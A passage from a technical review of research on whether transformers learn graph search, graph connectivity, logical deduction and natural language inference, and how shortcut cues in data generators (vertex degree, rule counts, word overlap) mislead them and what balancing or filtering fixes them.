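All the models in the table had six layers and were trained on 883 million examples. The star model's trouble with naïve graphs may come from tracing paths backwards, since the generator draws more than one parent for three in eight vertices in those graphs. The last row shows that balancing the lookaheads was not enough to teach the model a search of unlimited length.

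### Merging paths

Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful models search. For each vertex, the model keeps a record of the vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges records that overlap. In the example above, the first layer can record that A is reachable from the start in one step, B from A, and the goal from B. The second layer can add B to the start's record and the goal to A's. The third can then add the goal to the start's record. Because each layer merges records for every vertex in parallel, the distance they cover can double with each layer. Some models build the records backward from the goal.

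To find this mechanism, Saparov and colleagues set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value and noted which changes affected the answer. They then used activation patching to see which vertex names and positions each important attention weight depended on. Finally, they checked 2,000 new graphs for an unbroken series of merges linking every vertex on the correct path to the answer. They found one for almost every graph in the trained models but not in an untrained model. This is good evidence that the models merge paths, although Saparov and colleagues allow that the models may also use other heuristics.

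The mechanism also explains why training up to lookahead 12 generalised only to 13 and 14. Four doublings cover 16 steps, so a six-layer model has more layers than it needs. The training data doesn't penalise it for merging smaller records than it could, and many of its merges were smaller than they could have been. As a result, the model can search only slightly further than it had to in training.

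The task remained hard to learn even with balanced data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random seeds per size and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero. Eight layers could in theory cover more than 100 steps, so the failures were not due to a lack of depth. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to get past it.

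The shape of the graph also affects how well a model learns to tell whether a path exists. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each model on a single graph. Each example gave two vertices and whether a path led from the first to the second. The models did well on low-dimensional grids, where a path exists exactly when no coordinate decreases from the first vertex to the second, so comparing two short lists of numbers gives the answer. They had more trouble with graphs made up of many separate chains. Larger models did better on the grids but did not improve comparably on the chains.

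### Nearly perfect on random graphs, lost on two chains

Separate chains also exposed the shortcut in the second study, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Its graphs have edges that run both ways. The model reads a table of all the edges and must decide whether a path connects each pair of vertices. The generator creates graphs with 20 vertices and includes each possible edge with probability 0.08.

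After training on a billion of these graphs, two-layer transformers were nearly perfect on new ones. Ye and colleagues then tested them on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other), and accuracy fell almost to zero. The scoring may exaggerate the drop somewhat, because a graph counts as wrong if the model gets even one of its 190 vertex pairs wrong.

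The generator can produce these test graphs but almost never does. There are 20!/8 ways to arrange 20 labelled vertices into two chains of ten, and each arrangement has a probability of 0.08^18 × 0.92^172. Together they make up about 1 in 300 million graphs, so the training data would have included about three of them. The probability of generating two cliques is below 1 in 10^97.

The shortcut uses a vertex's degree, which is its number of edges. The vertices in these random graphs have 1.5 edges on average. A typical graph has one large connected group and some isolated vertices, so two vertices with many edges probably both belong to the large group. In the two-clique graph, every vertex has nine edges, so a rule based only on degree must give all 190 pairs the same answer, and at least 90 of those answers will be wrong.

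### How many steps each layer adds

Ye and colleagues explained the failure using a simplified transformer. It has no feed-forward layers, its attention weights don't have to add up to 1, and each layer appends its output to the earlier activations instead of adding it to them.

Let M be the matrix with a row and a column for each vertex, 1s on the diagonal and wherever two vertices share an edge, and 0s elsewhere. The entry of M^k for two vertices is positive exactly when they are at most k steps apart.

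Suppose a layer receives information covering m steps around each vertex. Its attention can link two vertices up to 2m steps apart, because their m-step neighborhoods overlap. It then copies the second vertex's information to the first, which extends the reach by another m steps. One layer can therefore go from M^m to M^(3m). The input covers one step, so a model with L layers covers 3^L steps, or 3 with one layer, 9 with two and 27 with three.

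Ye and colleagues proved that this is also the limit if none of the weights is negative, meaning that any such model with L layers fails on some graph with two connected vertices 3^L + 1 steps apart. The trained models closely matched this limit. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that, and the limit for three-layer models was 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

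The ends of a ten-vertex chain are 9 steps apart, which is within a two-layer model's capacity. The model's failure on the two-chain graphs must therefore come from the weights that training found.

### What strengthens the degree rule

If a layer treats vertex names as interchangeable, as they are in this task, its weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between vertices whose surroundings overlap, which is needed to compute powers of M. The other sums over all the vertices, whether or not a path connects them, and produces scores based on degree. The trained models' weights came close to this form even though Ye and colleagues did not impose it.

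Training goes through two phases. At first, raising the score of almost any connected pair lowers the loss, so both parts grow. In a one-layer model, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the easy pairs have almost no loss left, the remaining pairs determine whether the degree part keeps growing. Strengthening it slightly changes the loss in proportion to

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − q)/q over connected pairs),

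where D is the amount by which the change raises a pair's score, and q is the probability that the model currently gives to the pair being connected. The first sum is the penalty for linking separate groups and the second is the reward for linking vertices that belong together. If q is 99%, a connected pair adds only about 0.01 × D to the reward. If q is 10%, it adds 9 × D, enough to cancel the penalty from nine unconnected pairs with the same D.

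For a connected pair within capacity, the matrix-powering part can raise q towards 1, and the reward for using degree then fades. For a connected pair beyond capacity, that part contributes nothing, so q stays low unless the degree part raises it, and training continues to reward the shortcut however long it lasts. Disconnected graphs discourage the shortcut. In the 20-vertex data, a single graph can both encourage and discourage it, because an average of four vertices have no edges.

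In Chou and Hoang's parity task, counterexamples that a two-layer model could learn dominated the gradient late in training, which favoured the intended rule. In Ye and colleagues' task, some of the dominant examples were pairs that no setting of the matrix-powering weights could solve, and these favoured the shortcut.

### Training only within capacity

Ye and colleagues therefore discarded every training graph with two connected vertices more than 3^L steps apart. In one-layer models trained on 8-vertex graphs, this raised the matrix-powering part's share of the total squared weights to nearly 100% and stopped the degree part from growing.

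Discarding too much also caused failures. One layer can cover 3 steps, and a training maximum of 3 gave the best results on test graphs made of two chains. With a maximum of 2, the models solved the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones. With a maximum of 4, they struggled with both. Graphs at the limit of the model's capacity seem to teach it to use its full range. Similarly, Saparov and colleagues' models began to fail at lookaheads slightly longer than the longest in their training data.

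Ye and colleagues mixed in varying shares of graphs beyond capacity and found that a small share did no harm, so the filter doesn't have to be perfect. The models kept perfect accuracy on two-chain graphs as long as the matrix-powering part made up more than roughly 90% of the squared weights. Part of the shortcut can therefore remain in the weights without affecting the answers on this test.

The remedy also worked on ordinary two-layer transformers. When Ye and colleagues trained them only on 20-vertex graphs with a maximum distance of 9, the models generalised to two chains and to two cliques. They did not learn this by practising on the test cases, because the filter keeps two-chain graphs but does little to make them more common, and a billion filtered graphs would still include only a handful. The evidence that the mechanism changed is indirect for these models, since it rests mainly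 on test accuracy. For the simplified models, Ye and colleagues read the two parts directly from the weights.

### When a hard example helps

Differences in model capacity can reconcile the two remedies. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer models were deep enough for every search in the balanced data, since five doublings cover 32 steps and the longest search took 20. In Ye and colleagues' 20-vertex graphs, a path can be up to 19 steps long, but two layers cover only 9. By this account, training on a graph with a 12-step path helps a three-layer model but strengthens the shortcut in a two-layer one. Adding hard cases helps if the model can solve them. Cases it can't solve can entrench a shortcut and are at best wasted, as the extra carry cascades seem to have been for Quirke and colleagues' one-layer addition model.

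Adding layers to the ordinary transformers did not help in Ye and colleagues' experiments, even though a third layer raises the capacity to 27 steps, more than any path in a 20-vertex graph needs. Pairs beyond capacity are therefore only part of the problem. Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of training graphs near the deeper model's limit. If they are right, a deeper model, like Saparov and colleagues' naïve model, has too few long paths in its data to learn from. Designers who add layers may also have to add longer paths.

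A model with enough capacity can still learn a shortcut, as Chou and Hoang's one-layer models did. Models that found the intended rule did not always keep it. With stronger weight decay and 10% counterexamples, 21 of their 30 two-layer, two-head models reached perfect accuracy on the counterexamples at some point, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut.

### What the proof assumes

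The theory behind the 3^L limit covers only the simplified transformer with no negative weights. Without this restriction, a model could subtract one signal from another, and the proof doesn't rule out that this would let it cover longer distances. This seems to matter little in practice, because the limit still held when Ye and colleagues allowed negative weights during training. However, even their ordinary transformers differed from standard language models, because their attention set negative scores to zero instead of using the softmax function to make the attention weights add up to 1.

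A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes much of its conclusion. It shows that the degree part vanishes from the final weights if, at the end of training, the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. Ye and colleagues explain why graphs within capacity should meet this condition, but they don't prove that every such dataset will. The filtering experiments are therefore better evidence for the remedy than the theorem, which mainly explains why it works.

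### When the model writes out its search

Writing down intermediate steps removes most of the capacity limit, since the model has to find only one step at a time. Hard examples can still fail as training data, for a different reason. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains and a start vertex on one of them. The model writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and it gets a reward only if that chain contains the start vertex.

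A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the chain if enough training examples start close to the end. If all of them start far away, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. From a distant start, the untrained model jumps between chains so often that which end it reaches is nearly random, so the reward contains almost no information about which steps were good.

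Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require several steps. All the scores are for problems at difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on very simple problems failed too. The model could evidently solve problems at difficulty 15, so a lack of capacity does not explain the result in the first row. The model needed easier problems to get a useful training signal and moderately hard ones to extend what it had learned.

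*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) provides a stronger test, because its model learned without any hard graphs. The model had to perform depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the vertex it came from. All the training examples used the same small graph with its vertices randomly renamed. In it, a short chain leads to a hub with several dead-end neighbours, and the training search visits each neighbour in turn. Ma and Sojoudi proved that, with enough training, a two-layer transformer learns to make valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the model eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs.

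This result limits the case for adding hard examples but does not contradict it. A depth-first move depends only on the current vertex's edges and the search so far, so each step of a long search is no harder than a step of a short one. The set-up also leaves little room for shortcuts. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second, and they started the remaining weights in a symmetrical form that ideal training preserves. In effect, training adjusts only eight numbers, and no setting of them can represent a rule that depends on particular vertex names. The architecture therefore rules out some shortcuts that the generator would otherwise have to rule out. The proof also assumes that the prompt contains the whole graph. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most theory in this area makes the same assumption.

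Training is harder when a transformer has to learn all of its weights. Saparov and colleagues also tried depth-first search, and three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but the models still struggled more as the graphs grew. Their ordinary generator also produced very few searches that had to backtrack far. Inserting random amounts of padding between the visited vertices helped the model backtrack over longer distances more reliably, so they didn't need a new graph generator.

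Gaps in the training data also slowed the learning of Ma and Sojoudi's model but did not prevent it. In some test states, the current vertex had an edge leading back to the vertex the search had just come from. The training graph contained no such edges. The model needed about 500 times as much training to get all of these states right as it needed for the rest.

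## Logical deduction: removing one statistical cue at a time

An if-then rule is like a one-way edge in a graph, except that it can have several starting points that are all required. For example, "If smart and cautious, then sad" leads to "sad" only when "smart" and "cautious" are both true. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used such rules to test whether BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, could learn logical deduction. BERT is far behind current models, but they traced a single cue in unusual detail, from how the generator created it to what changed when they removed it.

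Each problem in the SimpleLogic task lists some facts about Alice ("Alice is tender"), a set of if-then rules with one to three conditions each, and a query ("Alice is dull?"). The model has to decide whether the query follows from the facts and rules. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has up to four rules per adjective, and requires up to six steps of reasoning. The meanings of the adjectives are irrelevant, so a rule may state that tender people are hypocritical.

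The model is supposed to learn forward chaining, which starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT has the capacity to do this by choosing its weights by hand. The first layer stores each rule's conditions and conclusion. In every later layer, attention copies the truth value of each conclusion to the conditions that mention the same adjective, and the feed-forward part then marks a rule's conclusion as true if all its conditions are true. Each of these later layers performs one step, and the 12-layer model solved every problem of up to 10 steps.

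### One problem, two generators

Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators that vary the size of SimpleLogic problems. Picking uniformly from all possible problems would almost never produce a smaller one, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

The rule-priority generator draws the facts and rules at random and works out the labels afterwards. Suppose it uses six adjectives, A to F, and draws the facts B and C and these rules:

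- if A and B, then D
- if B, then E
- if B and C, then F.

Forward chaining proves E and F. Nothing proves A, so D can't be proved either. The label is "true" if the generator picks F as the query and "false" if it picks D.

The label-priority generator assigns the labels first. It might label B, C, E and F true and A and D false, make B and C the facts, and then draw rules that agree with these labels. It could end up with the same three rules, but never with "if B and C, then D", because that would prove D, which is labeled false. The full program also sorts the adjectives into levels. Each adjective above the first level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same label as the adjective.

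Both generators can produce every SimpleLogic problem, including counterexamples to every shortcut. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 examples from each, with equal numbers at every depth from 0 to 6. For a provable query, depth is the number of steps in the shallowest proof.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
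| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining gives the right answer whichever program generated the problem, so the models must have learned something else. Training on problems from both generators did not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the label-priority program so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to little better than chance.

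### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable, but it never undoes an existing proof. If the small problem also had the rule "if E, then A", A would become provable, and so would D, while E and F would stay provable. A query is therefore more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, about half the queries are provable in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80 rules.

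More facts also make a query more likely to be provable, and more conditions per rule make it less likely. These cues come from logic itself, so most generators will produce some version of them. Their strength and even their direction can vary, though, as Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found when they measured how strongly various features correlated with the label in their own versions of the two generators:

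| Feature | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Number of rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Number of times the query's adjective appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |

In rule-priority data, the number of rules that conclude the query is a good predictor of the answer. In label-priority data it is almost useless, probably because every adjective above the first level has such a rule, whether the adjective is true or false. A model that relies on this count would do well on rule-priority data and badly on label-priority data.

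### Balancing the rule count

To remove the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded examples until half the queries were provable at each rule count. The stronger the cue, the more examples this discards. Of 2,322 examples with 80 rules, they could keep only 339, which were the few unprovable ones and an equal number of provable ones. To keep the original size and spread of rule counts, they had to generate ten times as many examples, 5.6 million in all. They balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data, because balancing those with up to 110 would have required more than 100 times as many examples.

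At depth 6, the results were:

| Test data | Trained on original data | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 88.3% | 94.4% |
| Label-priority | 57.3% | 68.1% |

The original model lost 7.2 percentage points when the cue disappeared from its test data, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the model's reliance on the rule count. That seems slightly too strong. The model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on the balanced test set than on the ordinary one, so the balanced problems may be somewhat harder for other reasons. The 10.8-point improvement on label-priority data is better evidence that the cue had hindered the model. But a model that had learned forward chaining would score close to 100%, not 68.1%.

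Removing several cues together is much harder. Suppose a fraction q of the examples with some combination of features is provable, and q is more than half. Balancing provable and unprovable examples means keeping only a fraction 2(1 − q) of them, so the generator has to produce at least 1/(2(1 − q)) times as many.

| Features held fixed | Provable | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
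| Also 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per rule or fact, on average | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers can't remove all such cues at once, because the work multiplies with each added feature and there are countless features, including some that nobody would think of. But their calculation applies to balancing the data by throwing examples away, and designers can also build the rare examples directly.

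### Near-twins and written derivations

Vompa and Tammet made small edits to copies of existing problems to flip their labels. They made provable queries unprovable by removing rules or facts, usually replacing each one with a similar item that did not restore the proof. They made unprovable queries provable by adding a rule that completed a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the label fell from 0.28 to 0.02, and the correlation between the number of rules that conclude the query and the label fell from 0.49 to 0.13.

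The altered problems, near-twins of the originals, cancel the cue by reversing it. Among the altered problems alone, the correlation with the number of rules is −0.25. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model able to tell altered problems from originals could still use the cue by applying it in opposite directions to the two groups.

They trained eight-layer transformers on rule-priority data and tested a second change, training the same model to write out the forward-chaining steps as a separate task. These written steps were not in the model's input when it answered directly, so training on them could help only by changing the shared weights. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers at depths up to 6.

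| Added to training | Rule-priority | Label-priority | Altered label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.2% | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Near-twins | 83.3% | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Written derivations | 98.4% | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| Both | 98.4% | 85.7% | 96.9% |

The derivations helped far more than the near-twins. Removing the cues could stop the model from learning. In models where each token could attend only to earlier tokens, adding near-twins without derivations cut accuracy on rule-priority problems from 87.9% to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these models had relied on the cues to lower their loss and had no usable training signal without them.

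These scores are not directly comparable with the BERT results, because Vompa and Tammet define depth differently for unprovable queries. Zhang and colleagues used the depth of a backward search from the query. Balancing by this measure leaves most unprovable problems with short forward derivations, so derivation length becomes another cue. Vompa and Tammet therefore balanced unprovable problems by the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to reach the point where nothing new can be derived.

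Direct answers also improved with capacity. As Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers to label-priority problems became about as accurate as answers with written steps, within the depths seen in training. Vompa and Tammet also tried to predict from each layer's activations whether the query was provable. With three conditions per rule, this worked only after about as many layers as there were steps. With one condition per rule, it worked in earlier layers, which suggests that the model was combining "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", much as the graph models merged paths. This evidence is correlational, and Vompa and Tammet think that the model may use a mixture of methods.

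### What still holds of the pessimism

The case for pessimism is much weaker when a model writes out its steps. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on rule-priority problems with the forward-chaining steps written out. It scored 100% on new rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones. BERT had learned shortcuts from the same kind of generator, but its training examples did not include the steps.

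Written steps also help on problems deeper than those in training. At depths 7 to 12, Vompa and Tammet's best eight-layer setup scored 87.1% on label-priority problems with written steps and 62.7% without them. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a transformer only on chain problems of at most four steps, and it generalised to problems of up to 11 steps.

György and colleagues are still concerned about the remaining 0.1%, because they want systems that deduce correctly on every input. They proved that covering all the inputs does not guarantee this. If two rules disagree on a share p of the examples, any learner with fewer than 1/(2p) examples has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify at least one of them. For instance, "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs of random 20-bit numbers. A learner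 therefore needs at least 524,288 examples, even though every pair is equally likely. György and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who started a transformer with weights that solved a logic task exactly and found that ordinary training could make it inexact.

Large models show the same gap between direct answers and written steps. When Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, the accuracy of direct answers to label-priority problems fell to about 50% from depth 2 onwards. With written steps, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both generators. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that recent models trained to reason before answering are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning follows textbook logic, but match everyday reasoning much less well where the two differ.

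So the pessimism was justified for small transformers that answer in one go after training on data from a single generator, but not for neural networks in general. It is still hard to tell which parts of a large model's training data helped it learn to deduce. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) withheld particular patterns of formulas from small models. Transformers reached 94% accuracy on unseen formulas but did worse on patterns with negation. Repeating the experiment with a large reasoning model would mean training seven versions of it, which the paper describes as too expensive.

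### When balancing a cue is enough

Balancing the rule count helped BERT only partly, but in other tasks balancing a single cue works well. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, used causal diagrams to work out when it does. They balanced a cue against the label by giving each example a weight proportional to

P(label) × P(cue) / P(label and cue together).

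This makes rare combinations count for more and leaves the cue and the label statistically independent.

In the simplest case, a model classifies a handwritten digit as above or below 5. The top of each image contains red or blue noise. In the causal diagram, a hidden factor influences both the label and the colour, so the colour predicts the label. The label determines the shape of the digit, the colour determines the noise, and there are no other connections.

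Balancing works here because the diagram meets two conditions. Among images with the same label, the shape of the digit is unrelated to the colour. Once the data is balanced, nothing else in the image helps predict the label if the shape is known. When Schrouff and colleagues tested models on images where colour and label were unrelated, balancing raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% overall, and from 38.0% to 83.6% in the worst-performing combination of label and colour. They also could not recover the colour from the balanced model's internal activations, which is some evidence that the mechanism had changed.

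The second condition fails if the image contains another cue. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was also related to the label and balanced only the colour. Accuracy was then 64.7% overall and 55.5% in the worst group. The condition also fails if the label influences the colour, because the colour then carries information about the label that balancing doesn't remove. In the experiment that tested this case, accuracy in the worst group was zero.

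Another task was to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where it was much more common among women. Balancing hair colour against gender raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other attributes were acting as cues.

SimpleLogic resembles the images with the green cross, because the number of facts and the length of the rules still predict the label after the rule count is balanced. It differs from all the image tasks in that its facts and rules determine the label completely, so forward chaining has the lowest possible loss both before and after balancing. Balancing can still change which method training finds, but the theory can't predict whether it will, because it describes only the predictor with the lowest possible loss.

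### Problems that no efficient generator can cover

Forward chaining is fast, so a SimpleLogic generator can label any problem it produces. For many other logic problems, finding the label is hard. In satisfiability, for example, a formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. If the answer is yes, any such choice is a certificate, meaning short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Problems whose "yes" answers have certificates form the class NP, and those whose "no" answers have them form coNP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP.

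Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers assume, any efficient generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem draws from an easier subproblem. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the example. The proof is short:

1. The generator turns a string of random bits into an example and its correct label. Since it is efficient, the string is fairly short.
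2. Anyone who has the string can rerun the generator and check that it produces this example with the label "yes". The string is therefore a certificate for "yes".
3. In the same way, the string behind a "no" example is a certificate for "no".
4. Deciding the label of the generator's examples is therefore in both NP and coNP. If this task were still NP-hard, the two classes would be equal.

The generator must therefore leave out some examples. The remaining subproblem can be easy, though it isn't necessarily. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an NP-hard problem for which the first bit is almost always enough to classify large examples from any efficient generator.

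They also trained LSTMs to predict whether one database query is contained in another, meaning that in every possible database, all its results are also results of the other. For example, "customers in Paris who bought shoes" is contained in "customers in Paris". Deciding containment is NP-complete for the kind of query they used. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and expanded it a hundredfold using rewrites that preserve the label. After training on 15 million pairs, the LSTMs scored 94.2% on new pairs made in the same way.

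The models did worse on two test sets that the theorem prover had labelled directly. The first contained all 537 million pairs of queries with two conditions each, and always answering "not contained" is more than 90% accurate on it. Accuracy was even lower on the second, which contained balanced pairs with ten and eight conditions. Those were the largest sizes in the training data, which may explain part of the further drop.

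Yehuda and colleagues did not identify the shortcut, but their list of rewrites suggests one. If the first query is contained in the second, adding conditions to the first or deleting them from the second keeps the label "yes". If it isn't contained, adding conditions to the second keeps the label "no". Repeated rewriting therefore tends to make the first query longer relative to the second in "yes" pairs and shorter in "no" pairs, so a model could do well by comparing their lengths. This would be an ordinary cue that better rewrites could reduce, so the experiment illustrates the risk but does not show that the theorem explains the failure.

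The theorem also doesn't explain why BERT failed on SimpleLogic. The task can be solved efficiently, and both of its generators are efficient and can produce every problem. BERT failed because of how often each kind of problem appeared and what it learned from them in training.

### Matched pairs and hard regions

Generators for satisfiability have to deal with both cues and expensive labels. NeuroSAT, a neural network that Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned from pairs of formulas that differ in a single place. The generator adds random clauses until a conventional solver finds that the formula has become unsatisfiable. For example, the clauses

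"A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B"

are all true only if A and B are both true. Adding "not A or not B" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Changing "not B" to "B" in that last clause makes it satisfiable again.

Reversing any one part of the last clause always makes the formula satisfiable. The formula had a solution before that clause was added, and that solution must make every part of the clause false, or the formula would still be satisfiable. Reversing one part therefore makes the clause true under that solution. Both formulas have the same number of clauses and mention each variable equally often, so these counts can't predict the label. Vompa and Tammet's near-twins match such counts only approximately.

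Another approach is to sample formulas from the region where satisfiability is most uncertain. Random formulas with few clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable, and those with many almost never are. Near the boundary, about half are satisfiable, so a generator can balance the labels without a different procedure for each label. Yehuda and colleagues chose their original query pairs in a similar way. Sampling this way removes overall size as a cue, but other features can still differ between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas of the same size. Matched pairs control for more of these features because each formula has an almost identical counterpart.

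Both methods need a solver. NeuroSAT's generator uses one to check the formula as it grows, and formulas near the boundary need one to determine their labels. In the worst case, a solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the formula. The theorem doesn't rule out these generators, because they don't meet its definition of efficient, but in practice they are limited to formulas easy enough for a solver to handle many thousands of them. Yehuda and colleagues used rewrites to avoid this computation, and the rewrites probably brought back the kind of size cue that their original sampling removed.

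## Natural language inference: word overlap and the number of counterexamples needed

Labeling logic problems takes a lot of computation because a solver has to find each label. In natural language inference (NLI), labeling takes almost no extra work because designers can ask people to write sentences that fit a given label. The NLI task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two widely used datasets, SNLI (about 550,000 pairs) and MultiNLI (about 425,000). A worker read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

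This generator produces the three labels almost equally often, but it does not control how people write. Most workers want to finish quickly, and the habits they fall into become cues to the label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on a loading dock, the neutral one is that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that throughout the data, workers made a statement vaguer to get an entailment, added a purpose or an adjective to get a neutral sentence, and used negation to get a contradiction. Workers also often contradicted a premise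 by describing people as asleep, which rules out almost any activity.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral. Words like "animal" and "outdoors" became some of the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses a sign of neutral hypotheses.

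To measure how much these habits reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same test with an LSTM. MultiNLI has one test set from the same genres as its training data ("matched") and one from other genres ("mismatched").

| Method | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
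|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

The first row shows that the classes were close to balanced, but a model given only the hypothesis could still label two thirds of SNLI correctly.

Full NLI models seem to have used the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so the cues may not explain the whole gap.

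Programs that generate hypotheses can also leave cues to the label. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and a hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six. In one of them, a program had made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise. This often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar predicted the label. Doing well without the premise isn't always a fault, because ordinary knowledge of the world is enough to judge some hypotheses. In another dataset, the model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was.

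Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing words such as "no" across the labels instead of deleting the easy examples. They point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a new cue. But a dataset that passed the hypothesis-only test could still contain cues that depend on both sentences. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for such cues in 65,000 SNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label. When the hypothesis replaced "man" with "woman", "dog" with "cat" or the like, the label was contradiction 91% of the time.

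### The word-overlap shortcut

Word overlap is another such cue. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of both hypotheses appears in the premise, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever this happens gets the first right and the second wrong.

The shortcut works on crowd-written data because deleting words from the premise is an easy way to write an entailed hypothesis. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If all labels are equally common, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise is therefore entailed about 96% of the time.

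*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) divided the word-overlap shortcut into three versions, each a special case of the one before, and counted the MultiNLI training examples that support and contradict each version.

| Shortcut: the premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Example it gets wrong | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
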